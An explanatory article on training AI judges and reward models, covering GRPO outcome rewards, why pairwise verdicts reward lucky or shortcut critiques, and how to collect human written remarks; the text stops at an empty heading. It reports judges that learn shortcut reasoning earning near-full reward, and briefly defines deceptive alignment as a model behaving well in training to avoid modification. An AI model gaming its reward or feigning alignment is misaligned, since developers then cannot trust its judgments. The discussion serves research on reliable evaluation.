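# Training AI judges from written human critiques instead of scores

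## How a language model is trained to judge

A judge is a language model that evaluates the output of other language models. It takes in a request and one or more answers, and returns a verdict, which is either a choice between two answers or a score for one. Many judges first write out their reasons in a critique. Developers need judges because most of what people ask of a language model has no answer key. A short program can check a sum or test a piece of code, but it can't check whether a story is engaging, and human graders are slow and cost money.

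An AI judge is usually trained on examples for which a person has recorded a number or a choice, and it is rewarded for reproducing that record, which contains little information. Some people who grade answers also write a sentence or two about what was wrong with them. Researchers have recently begun to reward judges for giving reasons that agree with these remarks. Whether this is worth the extra effort depends on how well the usual method works without them.

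### Where the verdicts go

In benchmarks, a judge replaces human graders. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives two well-known examples: AlpacaEval, which counts how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answer to a baseline answer, and MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores the answers directly. A judge can also filter answers. In a procedure called best-of-N, the developer samples several answers to one request and keeps only the one the judge rates best.

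The most consequential use of a judge's verdicts is as the reward for training another model, called the downstream model. A wrong verdict then affects what that model learns, while in a benchmark it would only misreport a model's performance.

A judge can be pairwise, comparing two answers, or pointwise, scoring one answer at a time. Pairwise judges are prone to position bias, meaning their verdict may change when the order of the two answers is swapped. To counter this, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed *J1*, a judge developed at Meta, each pair in both orders and rewarded it only if it got both right. Pointwise judges don't have this bias because they never see two answers together.

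### Ratings and preference labels

The human judgments in the training data are usually scalar ratings or preference labels. A scalar rating is a single number for one answer, such as 3 out of 5 for helpfulness. A preference label records which of two answers is better, without reasons.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both ratings and comparisons on the same answers. Annotators rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then compared the pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The two signals mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But where two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them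 in 45.5% of cases. A comparison captures differences too small to show on a five-point scale, but its label alone does not record whether the better answer was any good.

Labels are noisy too. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce, was only 0.489 on the raw preferences. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers dropped outlying annotations, pairs with a wide spread of opinion, and pairs that averaged out to a tie. So a judge trained on the cleaned data learns from few of the cases on which people really disagree.

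The annotators also had to justify each preference in writing. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the scheme to 40,476 samples in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, with three to five annotators per sample, each justifying their choice in 10 to 50 words. Many such written justifications therefore exist, but the standard way of training a judge does not use them.

### A number alone, or a critique first

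The classic reward model outputs only a number. Developers take a language model, replace the layer that produces words with one that produces a score, and train it on preference labels. For each pair the training process minimizes

loss = −log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) ),

where r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns the gap between the scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two answers score alike, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 3 points the loss falls to 0.05, and if it trails by 3 points the loss is 3.05. Only the gap counts, so a score means nothing by itself.

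A reward model that outputs only a number has to weigh everything in a single pass through the network, without writing out any reasoning. A generative reward model writes a critique first and then gives its verdict. Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a request to sort 9.01, 9.9 and 9.11 in descending order. One answer is right, and the other puts 9.11 first but is written in a tidy sentence. The number-only model returns 4.8 and 4.7, and nobody can tell what the 0.1 gap means. The generative model writes that 9.9 is larger than 9.11, which a reader can check.

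Three groups built critique-writing into reward models in 2024, each with a different source for the critiques.

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, had a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, write critiques of each answer. They trained a smaller model to imitate those critiques, had it write its own, and then trained it to produce a score after reading what it had written. On RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model has to pick the better of two answers, accuracy rose by 4.65 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 for one with 70 billion. Human critiques would have been ideal, they wrote, and the larger model was an approximation. (It also supplied the preference labels.)

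Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, used an outside model to write the critiques. Their reward model read each critique along with the answer and returned a number. They estimated that one high-quality critique was equivalent to about 40 ordinary preference pairs, but the benefit depended heavily on the starting model. When they began with a model that already had further fine-tuning and preference training, even critiques by GPT-4 Turbo, the best critic they tried, lowered accuracy on chat, safety and reasoning and raised it only on the trick questions.

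The third method, Critic-RM, does not need a stronger model. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a model write several critiques of each answer, each with a score, and kept only the critiques whose scores agreed with the human preference label. They reported accuracy gains of 3.7% to 7.3% over standard reward models and prompted judges.

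None of these models earned anything for agreeing with a person's reasons. The critiques came from a machine, and where people had a say, as in Critic-RM, they had it through the label. The gains were also less dependable than they first looked. When Huang and colleagues retrained two of the designs on the HelpSteer2 preferences, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the Critique-out-Loud design scored 77.3 on RewardBench, exactly what a number-only model scored, and the design with outside critiques scored 75.6. (They were promoting a rival method, but the comparison held the base model and the data fixed.)

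That year, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a model to reproduce human annotators' written justifications and then state the choice. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench. The same model trained to output only the choice scored 90.0, and their best number-only model scored 94.1. Imitation may be a poor way to use written justifications, since it penalizes a model for making the annotator's point in different words.

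### Rewarding the verdict

In 2025 the field moved to reinforcement learning. Instead of copying critiques, the judge writes its own, and training reinforces whatever led to a good result. In the usual setup "good" has a very simple definition:

outcome reward = 1 if the verdict matches the human label, and 0 otherwise.

Much of the method's appeal is that no one has to supply example critiques. Whitehouse and colleagues did not need human labels either. They made 22,000 pairs of answers in which they already knew which was better, for example by pairing a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. Their 70-billion-parameter judge scored 69.6 on a large benchmark of preferences, compared with 67.9 for an earlier judge trained on the same pairs without live trial and error. Most of the improvement came on questions with checkable answers, where the score rose from 70.2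 to 72.9. On the part of the benchmark that records human preferences, the score rose only from 65.6 to 66.3.

Others followed with variations. Huang and colleagues added a penalty for bad formatting and a term for how strongly the judge prefers one answer. *JURIST* (2026) describes a judge of computer code that is rewarded for selecting a solution that passes the tests, so its training uses no human annotation. *JudgePanel* (2026) lists JudgeLRM and CompassJudger-2 among the other judges trained by reinforcement learning. By September 2026, reinforcement learning on the verdict was the dominant approach, according to Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*. They also pointed out that it leaves the annotators' written rationales unused.

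### GRPO, with numbers

Most of these judges are trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning. Older methods train a second network to predict the reward, and the main model learns from the difference between the predicted and actual reward. GRPO drops the second network and compares the model's outputs with one another.

For each training example the judge produces a group of rollouts, which are complete outputs with a critique and a verdict. Sampling involves chance, so the rollouts differ. Each one gets a reward, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

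advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the human label is A and the judge produces four rollouts, of which three choose A.

| Rollout | Verdict | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| 2 | A | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| 3 | B | 0 | −0.75 | −1.73 |
| 4 | A | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.75, and the standard deviation is 0.433, the square root of the average squared difference from the mean (0.1875). Training then makes the text of rollouts 1, 2 and 4 somewhat more likely and that of rollout 3 a good deal less likely, within limits on how much one update may change the model. If only one rollout had been right, it would get +1.73 and the three wrong ones −0.58 each. An advantage measures how an output compares with other outputs for the same prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human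 Feedback* (2025) explains, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one.

Every token (a word or a piece of one) in a rollout gets the same advantage. The sentence that names the decisive flaw and the filler around it both get +0.58. Rollouts 1, 2 and 4 all get the same advantage, even if one of them reached A for a bad reason.

Suppose all four rollouts choose A. Every reward is 1, the mean is 1, and every difference from the mean is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so computing the advantage would mean dividing 0 by 0. To avoid this, programmers set a small positive minimum for the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does, and each advantage is then exactly 0. The same happens when all four rollouts are wrong. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) shows that the update is then zero too, because every term in it is multiplied by an advantage, so the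 judge learns nothing from that example.

A judge's rollouts often all agree, because it has only two answers to choose between. If a judge is right 90% of the time on every pair, and its rollouts are independent, all four will agree in about 66% of groups, wasting two thirds of the computation. For a judge that guesses at random, the figure is 12.5%, so the waste grows as the judge improves.

*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, addresses the same problem in mathematics by discarding every prompt on which the rollouts are all right or all wrong, and sampling more until the batch is full. This step, the last of several additions, raised the model's score from 42 to 50 points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

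Finer-grained verdicts also help when a judge supplies the rewards for training a downstream model. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares judges that answer true or false with judges that rate from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the share of groups with identical rewards in seven of eight settings, and the downstream models trained with them scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons.

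### One item in full

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that shows every component of the training data. The prompt asks for the main causes of the French Revolution. Answer A lists economic crisis, social inequality under the Ancien Régime, Enlightenment ideas and the cost of France's part in the American Revolution. It adds that the Third Estate paid heavy taxes while nobles and clergy kept their privileges. Answer B attributes the revolution mainly to Louis XVI, a weak leader who could not control the country, and to popular anger and a wish for American-style democracy.

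The preference label is A. The human remarked that B contains historical inaccuracies, such as blaming the revolution mainly on the king's weakness, while A is accurate.

The judge's critique is different. It describes both answers as factually correct and favors A for its structure, because A sets out several connected factors, which makes a complex event easier to follow. Its verdict, A, matches the label, so the outcome reward is 1.

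## Why a correct verdict teaches a judge little

The judge in the French Revolution example earned the full reward for a critique that got the facts wrong, and training then makes similar critiques more likely. How much this matters depends on how easily a judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. If it rarely happened, rewards for sound critiques would outweigh it, and there would be little need to collect written critiques from people.

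### Guessing between two answers

A judge that picks at random between two answers will be right half the time. Wang and colleagues, who published the French Revolution example, see this as the main weakness of outcome rewards for judges. A mathematics problem, by contrast, usually has so many possible answers that a correct one is good evidence of correct reasoning. Developers who train models on mathematics often drop multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. They can't rewrite a comparison that way, because choosing between the two answers is the task.

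Suppose a judge compares two answers. If it finds the real difference between them, it always chooses correctly; otherwise, it guesses. If it guesses in 40 of 100 rollouts, it earns a reward for the 60 in which it found the difference and for about 20 lucky guesses. About a quarter of the rewards then go to rollouts with bad reasons.

| Share of rollouts that are guesses | Accuracy with two possible answers | Sound rollouts per 100 rewarded, two possible answers | Sound rollouts per 100 rewarded, 1,000 possible answers |
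|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 89 | 99.98 |
| 40% | 80% | 75 | 99.93 |
| 60% | 70% | 57 | 99.85 |
| 80% | 60% | 33 | 99.60 |

The last column applies to the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Guesses are so rarely right there that even a model that guesses four times out of five gets almost all its rewards for sound reasoning.

Models sometimes reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck, but this seems to be uncommon. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a problem that asks for m + n, where a model can get both numbers wrong and the sum right because 9 + 20 and 7 + 22 both make 29. In another case, a model solves a wrong equation, gets −827, and writes the correct answer, 73, on the next line. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 pieces of reasoning that contained an error but ended in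 a right answer. In 22 of them the argument for the answer was still valid, for example because the model had repaired the error or because the error concerned a side issue. The other two lacked a valid argument, and one of those answered a question that asked, among other things, whether a quantity went up or down.

Real judges seldom guess blindly, but they do use shortcuts, which can be right more often than chance. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation and feels terrible about it. The judge picks the right reply because it has bullet points, although the reply is better because it is sympathetic. Tidy answers are often good, so a judge that favors them will receive many rewards. If a judge relies on a shortcut in 40 of 100 rollouts, the shortcut is right 75% of the time, and the other 60 verdicts are all correct, then a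 third of its rewards (30 of 90) are for verdicts reached for bad reasons.

### How far guessing weakens the reward

Outcome reward still favors sound critiques on average, because they lead to the right verdict more often than guesses do. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved this for a simplified version of GRPO. Let p be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning ends in a right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. In a large group of rollouts, the average advantages approach

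sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is larger than β, sound reasoning gains and unsound reasoning loses. How much they gain and lose depends on the gap. The figures below assume that 60% of rollouts are sound and that sound reasoning always leads to the right verdict.

| Chance that unsound reasoning is right (β) | Average advantage, sound | Average advantage, unsound |
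|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 0.5 | +0.50 | −0.75 |
| 0.75 | +0.33 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | +0.20 | −0.31 |

Random guessing therefore removes about two fifths of the signal, and a good shortcut removes more. The signal is also noisier than the averages show. In the second row, a lucky guess gets +0.50, the same as a sound critique. Guesses do worse on average only because the unlucky ones get −2.00.

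The proof assumes that sound reasoning reaches the correct answer more often than unsound reasoning does (α > β). Wen and colleagues justify this by the logical habits a model picks up in pretraining. They tested the idea on mathematics, where the assumption is plausible, and found that reinforcement learning improved the reasoning as well as the answers. The assumption is less safe for a judge. Careful checking takes many steps and can go wrong, and human labels are noisy, so even a sound critique sometimes ends in a verdict that disagrees with the label. If sound reasoning and a shortcut both match the label 80% of the time, both have an average advantage of zero, and if the shortcut matches it more often, training favors the shortcut.

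A model's answer doesn't always depend on the reasoning it writes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that on some tasks, cutting a model's reasoning short left its predicted answers essentially unchanged. The models could solve many of the tasks without writing out any reasoning. In such cases, rewarding correct answers can raise accuracy without changing the reasoning.

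### How much a label can carry

In information theory, one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Feedback that can take n values carries at most log₂ n bits.

| Feedback | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Preference label | 2 | 1 bit |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| Remark naming one of 16 faults | 16 | 4 bits |
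| Remark naming one of 1,000 faults | 1,000 | 10 bits |

By this count, a remark conveys more information than a rating from 0 to 100 only if the annotator has more than 101 faults to choose from. An annotator who picks from a short list of stock complaints may convey less than one who rates carefully. But the count measures only the amount of information, not what it is about. A remark can name the fault that lowered an answer's rating to 62, which the rating alone does not identify.

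These figures are upper limits because they assume that every value is equally likely, that the annotator makes no mistakes and that the learner understands the feedback. If a judge already predicts the label with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, the label carries only 0.47 bits on average. If the two answers are equally likely to win but annotators pick the wrong one 10% of the time, the label carries at most 0.53 bits. Raters who use only multiples of ten have 11 values to choose from, so their ratings carry at most 3.5 bits each. Remarks also convey less information when they are vague or the learner misreads them.

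Sampling more rollouts does not get around the limit, because every rollout that chooses A gets the same reward. 800 rollouts provide no more information about the human's opinion of that pair than eight do. Wang and colleagues trained on 36,255 pairs from HelpSteer3. Their labels hold at most 36,255 bits, or about 4.5 kilobytes, the size of a 700-word plain text file.

A label also doesn't show which quality decided the choice. Wang and colleagues describe a preference as a weighted sum of qualities such as accuracy, politeness and length, with weights that change from one request to the next. For a factual question, accuracy far outweighs politeness. A model that sees only labels has to infer the weights from many examples, and if the preferred answers tend to be detailed, it may learn to favor detail everywhere. Wang and colleagues think a judge that writes a critique is less likely to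 make this mistake than a model that outputs only a number, because the judge has to name the qualities that matter in each case. But the label still doesn't show whether the judge named the right ones.

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie et al., 2025) shows how much faster a learner can be when its feedback contains more than a reward. In one example, the learner has to find a hidden solution with L steps and S options at each step. The table shows how the difficulty grows under four kinds of feedback, with figures for ten options and five steps.

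| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows with | S = 10, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| The correct version of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

With only right or wrong to go on, the learner has to try every combination. Once it knows where the first mistake is, it can solve one step at a time. (The numbers show rates of growth, not exact counts of attempts. The underlying measure, the transfer eluder dimension, is roughly the longest run of attempts in which each one could still teach the learner something new about the reward.)

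The results hold only if the learner can tell which candidate solutions a piece of feedback rules out, and if the feedback points to the truth on average. The learner can't learn anything from random text. Xu and colleagues prove that if the feedback distinguishes good attempts from bad at least as well as a reward would, learning from it is no harder than learning from the reward.

The learner in the proof tries things out and reads the responses without any change to its weights, so the proof does not carry over directly to training a judge. In one respect a judge is worse off than the learner in the example, because it can earn the reward with a bad critique, while that learner earns it only if every step is right. A human remark also differs slightly from the feedback in the table. The annotator comments on the two answers and has never seen the judge's critique, so the remark is closest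 to a fragment of the full solution, giving one point that a good critique should contain.

### How often judges are right for the wrong reasons

Wang and colleagues compared how often models reached the right result with bad reasoning on two tasks. In the first, models solved mathematics problems from the MATH-500 test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked their working against reference solutions. In the second, models chose between two answers from HelpSteer3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked how well their critiques agreed with the human remarks. Models often gave a bad critique with a right verdict, but it was extremely rare for them to solve a mathematics problem correctly with bad working.

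The paper also reports each judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 and finds that wrong verdicts almost always come with bad critiques. We can use these figures to estimate β, the chance that a judge whose critique is bad still reaches the right verdict.

| Judge | Accuracy | Right verdicts with a bad critique | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.10% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.62% | 58% |
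| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 65.0% | 44.24% | 45% |

All three estimates are close to 50%, as expected from the guessing argument. When these judges miss the point the human made, their verdicts are about as accurate as a coin toss. The estimates are rough, and they rest on the assumption that every wrong verdict has a bad critique.

The comparison with mathematics is not quite fair, because a reference solution shows whether the working is valid, while a remark records only what one person thought worth writing down. The rate also depends on the test. Lai and colleagues measured a rate of 12.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same dataset, using references that a model had compiled from several annotators' comments. All three judges date from the first half of 2025.

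In February 2026, a broader study by Wang, Liu and colleagues, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested 19 models on 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3. GPT-5 first split the annotators' remarks into separate points, an average of 4.37 per comparison. Each judge gave a verdict and a fixed number of reasons, such as five, and another model counted how many of the human points appeared among them. A judge's rationale consistency is the average share of human points that its reasons included. The best judges scored only about 0.4.

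Judges with similar accuracy could have very different scores. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller relative o3-mini agreed with the human labels about equally often, but the rationale consistency of o3-mini was almost 50% lower. In one comparison, a user had asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The annotators preferred answer B and made four points:

- Answer A left out the product's name.
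- It used hashtags, which do not belong in such an advertisement.
- It went over the limit.
- Answer B left out the idea of playing in advance, which the user had asked for.

Both judges chose B. The reasons o3 gave matched every point except the one about hashtags, while none of o3-mini's reasons matched. It praised B for its emoji, its clear labels and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", and it didn't check the length of either answer.

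Replacing the model that did the matching barely changed the scores. The judges also ranked similarly on a separate set of 207 creative writing comparisons with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85). The newest judges in the study, from the Gemini 3 family, came out in late 2025, so the 0.4 does not measure the best models of 2026.

The same researchers also trained a Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3 with a reward for the verdict alone, to see how this affected its reasons. Its rationale consistency fell from 0.2505 to 0.2108, and on creative writing from 0.2385 to 0.1677. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.76% to 61.97%. The model was replacing careful checking with easier cues that earned nearly the same reward, as one would expect if the gap between α and β is small.

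*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* calls this pattern, in which a judge gives right verdicts for wrong reasons, "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually describes a model that pursues its own goals and behaves well in training so that its developers won't change it. The paper's experiments do not show that any judge was trying to mislead anyone.

### Reasons the annotator did not write down

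All these measurements use the human remark as the standard, but a judge can have a good reason that the annotator never mentioned. HelpSteer3's word limit left annotators no room to list every reason. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and adds that a critique can resemble the human's reasons and still rest on unsupported claims.

The objection applies especially to the 0.4. When GPT-5 split up the remarks, it kept only points about faults, so a judge could get no credit for correctly describing the strengths of the better answer. Some comparisons had six or seven human points, more than a list of five reasons can match. Two people who prefer the same answer also would not write identical lists, so a perfect score is not a realistic target.

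Other findings are harder to explain away. In the French Revolution example, the judge called the inaccurate answer correct, which contradicts the annotator's point rather than just omitting it. Rationale consistency fell during training when the same model was measured against the same remarks, so gaps in the remarks can't easily account for the drop. And a reader can tell without any remark that a judge who only praises one answer hasn't compared it with the other.

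It may therefore be possible to check a critique without any human remarks. Sun and colleagues had models check whether the answers supported the critique's claims, whether the critique covered the important differences, and whether the verdict followed from it. They then trained judges with 8 billion parameters to prefer the better of two judgments. In some training pairs, both judgments had the same correct verdict but reasons of different quality, so an outcome reward would score them equally.

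Without those pairs, training raised agreement with the human points in HelpSteer3 from 0.2059 to 0.2212. With them it reached 0.2624, although the judge had never seen a human remark in training. These results, from October 2026, are the most recent on this test. (The score also rewards a judge for putting the matching reasons first, so it is not comparable with the 0.4.)

This approach depends on a model that can find the important differences by itself. Wang and colleagues labeled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to do the same. The model labeled about 73% of them correctly when it assessed each critique directly, and about 92% when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human remark. Both figures are uncertain with so few examples, but the difference suggests the annotators had noticed faults the model would otherwise have missed.

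## Collecting human remarks that can be used for training

Human annotators notice faults that a model overlooks, but a judge can learn from their remarks only if the remarks are clear enough for a program to compare with a critique. The organizers have to decide what to ask for, how much annotators should write, whether to give them a list of error types, how many people should see each item, and how to treat items that get no comments.

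### Asking annotators for reasons

Researchers were collecting people's reasons for their labels long before AI judges existed. In 2007 Omar Zaidan, Jason Eisner and Christine Piatko asked people who labeled film reviews as positive or negative to highlight the passages that justified the label. A classifier trained on the labels plus these "annotator rationales" was more accurate than one trained on labels alone. In 2018 Braden Hancock and colleagues asked labelers for a sentence explaining each label. A program turned the sentences into labeling rules and applied them to many unlabeled examples. This is a form of weak supervision, in which each rule may be crude or wrong but the rules together make a usable training signal.

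Having to give a reason might also improve the label itself, because the annotator has to look harder. In 2016 Tyler McDonnell and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether web pages were relevant to a search and copy out the passage that supported each judgment. The judgments became more reliable, and practiced workers took almost no extra time. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) also cites research in which asking for a justification improved crowd workers' judgments. (So, oddly, did limiting their time.)

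*ER-Test* (2022) is less encouraging, because its annotators agreed slightly less about the labels when they also had to mark the words that explained them. Fleiss' kappa, which is like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two annotators, was 0.70 with explanations and 0.74 without. These annotators had already passed a qualifying task, and the researchers had removed anyone who submitted careless work, so there may have been little carelessness left for explanations to reduce. Lower agreement also doesn't necessarily mean less accurate labels. Still, organizers should pay for reasons because they want to use them, and not count on getting better labels.

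### One mistake in four formats

Machine translation researchers have the longest experience with different ways of recording faults. In an example from *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues, 2026), an English sentence says that train passengers will pay a bit more to travel in air-conditioned and first-class carriages because of a new tax. The translation into Malayalam, a language of southern India, leaves out the carriages, so the increase seems to apply to all train passengers.

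The simplest format is a bare rating from 0 to 100, which translation researchers call Direct Assessment. A free-form remark describes the fault in the annotator's own words. The other two formats are more structured.

In Error Span Annotation (ESA) (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), the annotator highlights each faulty part of the translation and marks it as minor or major, then rates the whole segment from 0 to 100. Missing words can't be highlighted, so omissions have a special tag.

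Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) also requires an error type for every highlighted span, chosen from a hierarchy. The score usually comes from a formula:

MQM score = −5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors).

The table shows how each format might record the missing carriages. The remark is real, but the ratings and severities are made up for illustration.

| Format | What the annotator records |
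|---|---|
| Bare rating | 65 |
| Free remark | Missed "to travel AC and first class" |
| ESA | Something missing, major; overall 65 |
| MQM | Something missing; accuracy, omission; major; score −5 |

For this mistake, the free remark contains more than the ESA record, which shows that something is missing but not what. Some versions of MQM also collect that detail. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists highlight the matching words in the source, submit a corrected translation and add an optional comment, which is a lot of work for one sentence.

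The MQM formula also has quirks because it adds up errors. Kocmi and colleagues point out that a text with two major errors scores −10, but the same text repeated twice scores −20, although it is no worse. One mistake can also count twice. A German translation of a sentence about entering "the burrata dimension" used the verb for entering data, which also led to the wrong auxiliary, so the annotator had to mark two places. The ESA rating, 70, does not depend on the number of errors marked.

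### Whether to fix the error types

Labeling error types did not help to rank translation systems. Kocmi and colleagues compared 12 systems and a human translator, which makes 78 pairs, and used an independent set of careful MQM annotations as the standard. ESA, which does not record error types, and a repeat of MQM with new annotators each matched the standard's order on 94.9% of the pairs.

Error types are useful for training a judge in a way that rankings don't show, because a program can compare two type labels much more easily than two sentences. But a long list of types is hard to apply. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the core version of MQM has 36 subcategories and the full version about 200. MQM includes both "Date format" and "Date/time", yet has no category for tautology, a common fault in Russian. An annotator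 who is unsure between two overlapping types will choose inconsistently, and a judge trained on those labels will lose reward when it doesn't match an arbitrary choice.

Sindhujan and colleagues gave annotators five error types (untranslated, addition, mistranslation, fluency error and other) and asked them to name the faulty words, but let them phrase their remarks as they liked. The four specific types seem to have been enough, because when a model later sorted the faults in the test translations, it put none under "other".

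### What remarks cost

Researchers often describe remarks as cheap to collect, but they seldom measure how long collecting them takes. Sindhujan and colleagues write that their format keeps annotation time and mental effort manageable and that ESA and MQM are costly, but they don't report annotation times for any of the three. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that an MQM annotation can cost up to ten times as much as a bare rating, partly because trained experts can charge twice as much as other annotators. The estimate also relies on a difference in speed that they call anecdotal.

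Some papers report time or pay for related tasks. Popov and colleagues cite median times from earlier ESA and MQM studies and report their own. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of documents with human rationales, gives average times for highlighting all the evidence in a document, and *ER-Test* reports annotator pay.

| Task | Time or pay per item | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ESA, earlier studies | 34 seconds | Popov and colleagues |
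| MQM, earlier studies | 49 seconds | Popov and colleagues |
| ESA, annotators with tested English | 2.46 minutes | Popov and colleagues |
| Detailed error marking, professional translators | 6.31 minutes | Popov and colleagues |
| Highlighting evidence in a film review | 5 minutes | *ERASER* |
| Highlighting evidence in a text of 800 to 1,500 tokens | 21 minutes | *ERASER* |
| Highlighting evidence in a medical document | 31 minutes | *ERASER* |
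| Label only | $0.25 | *ER-Test* |
| Explanation only | $0.30 | *ER-Test* |
| Label and explanation | $0.35 | *ER-Test* |

None of these rows is for a free-form remark. In *ER-Test*, the closest comparison, adding an explanation to a label raised the pay by 40%, but annotators marked words instead of writing sentences, and the researchers set the pay from a rough guess of how long the work would take. Such guesses can be badly wrong. *ERASER* paid $1.50 per task, but each task took 21 minutes, longer than its researchers had expected, so the pay came to about $4.30 an hour.

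Typing speed gives a rough lower limit on how long a remark takes to write. At 40 words a minute, a five-word remark takes about 8 seconds and a 50-word justification takes 75 seconds, not counting time to think. Remarks like the Malayalam ones are therefore plausibly quicker to collect than MQM annotations, but writing a paragraph of reasons may well take longer than making the judgment it explains.

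Annotators may save only a little time by correcting a machine's draft. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), starting from an automatic system's error marks reduced annotation time by 12% for Chinese to English and by only 2% for English to German.

Recording what annotators do on the screen takes none of their time. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PERSONAJUDGE*, with 32 trained annotators and 4,200 judgments. They logged each annotator's actions, then had the annotators watch a replay and explain their decisions aloud. A language model predicted each annotator's verdicts after seeing a few of that person's earlier ones. The best setup was 9.9 percentage points more accurate than the same kind of model with no examples. Spoken reasons helped most but took the most effort to collect, while the screen logs often lowered accuracy.

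### How many annotators, and what silence means

The number of errors marked depends more on the annotators than on the format. Kocmi and colleagues ran ESA twice with different people, and the first group marked 0.45 errors per segment while the second marked 1.00. Popov and colleagues compared annotations from a translation competition with their own on the same English to Russian segments. The competition's annotators marked 0.65 errors per segment. Popov's annotators, whose English had been tested and who had much more time, marked 3.34 using the same format. Professional translators using a more detailed format marked 4.66. An organizer with extra money would probably gain more from better annotators than from a more detailed format.

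A lack of remarks is therefore weak evidence of quality. The competition's annotators found only 21% of the errors that the professional translators marked, and Popov's own ESA group found 52%. The table shows how often all the annotators would miss a given error if they worked independently and each had the same chance of finding it.

| Annotators per item | All miss it, if each finds 21% | All miss it, if each finds 52% |
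|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 48% |
| 2 | 62% | 23% |
| 3 | 49% | 11% |
| 5 | 31% | 3% |

Three hurried annotators would all overlook about half of the faults. The real figures are probably worse, because a subtle fault is hard for everyone. (The professionals are not a perfect standard either: they marked only 65% of the errors that Popov's ESA group found.)

The Malayalam guidelines let annotators leave the remark blank if they saw no fault. A blank may mean that the translation is good, that the annotator missed a fault, or that the annotator didn't bother to write a remark. The rating helps to tell these apart. A blank next to a 95 is probably approval, but next to a 60 it is more likely a missing remark, and a training program shouldn't treat it as evidence that the translation has no faults. A box marked "no fault found" would remove some of the doubt with one extra click.

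### The Malayalam collection

Sindhujan and colleagues call their format Translation Quality Remarks. The dataset contains 5,000 short segments from news, financial and legal texts, machine-translated from English. Three annotators rated each segment from 0 to 100 and could add a remark. Every week a native speaker from outside the main team reviewed a random sample, and the researchers used this feedback to make the annotations more consistent.

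The annotators' ratings agreed very closely, with an average Pearson correlation of 0.952 between pairs, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. This doesn't measure whether their remarks agree. The correlation would be just as high if three annotators lowered their ratings by the same amount for three different faults. In the train example, two annotators named the missing phrase, and the third wrote only "Missed some parts". Any of the three remarks could accompany a rating of 65, but only the first two would help a program tell whether a critique had found the right omission.

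### HelpSteer3

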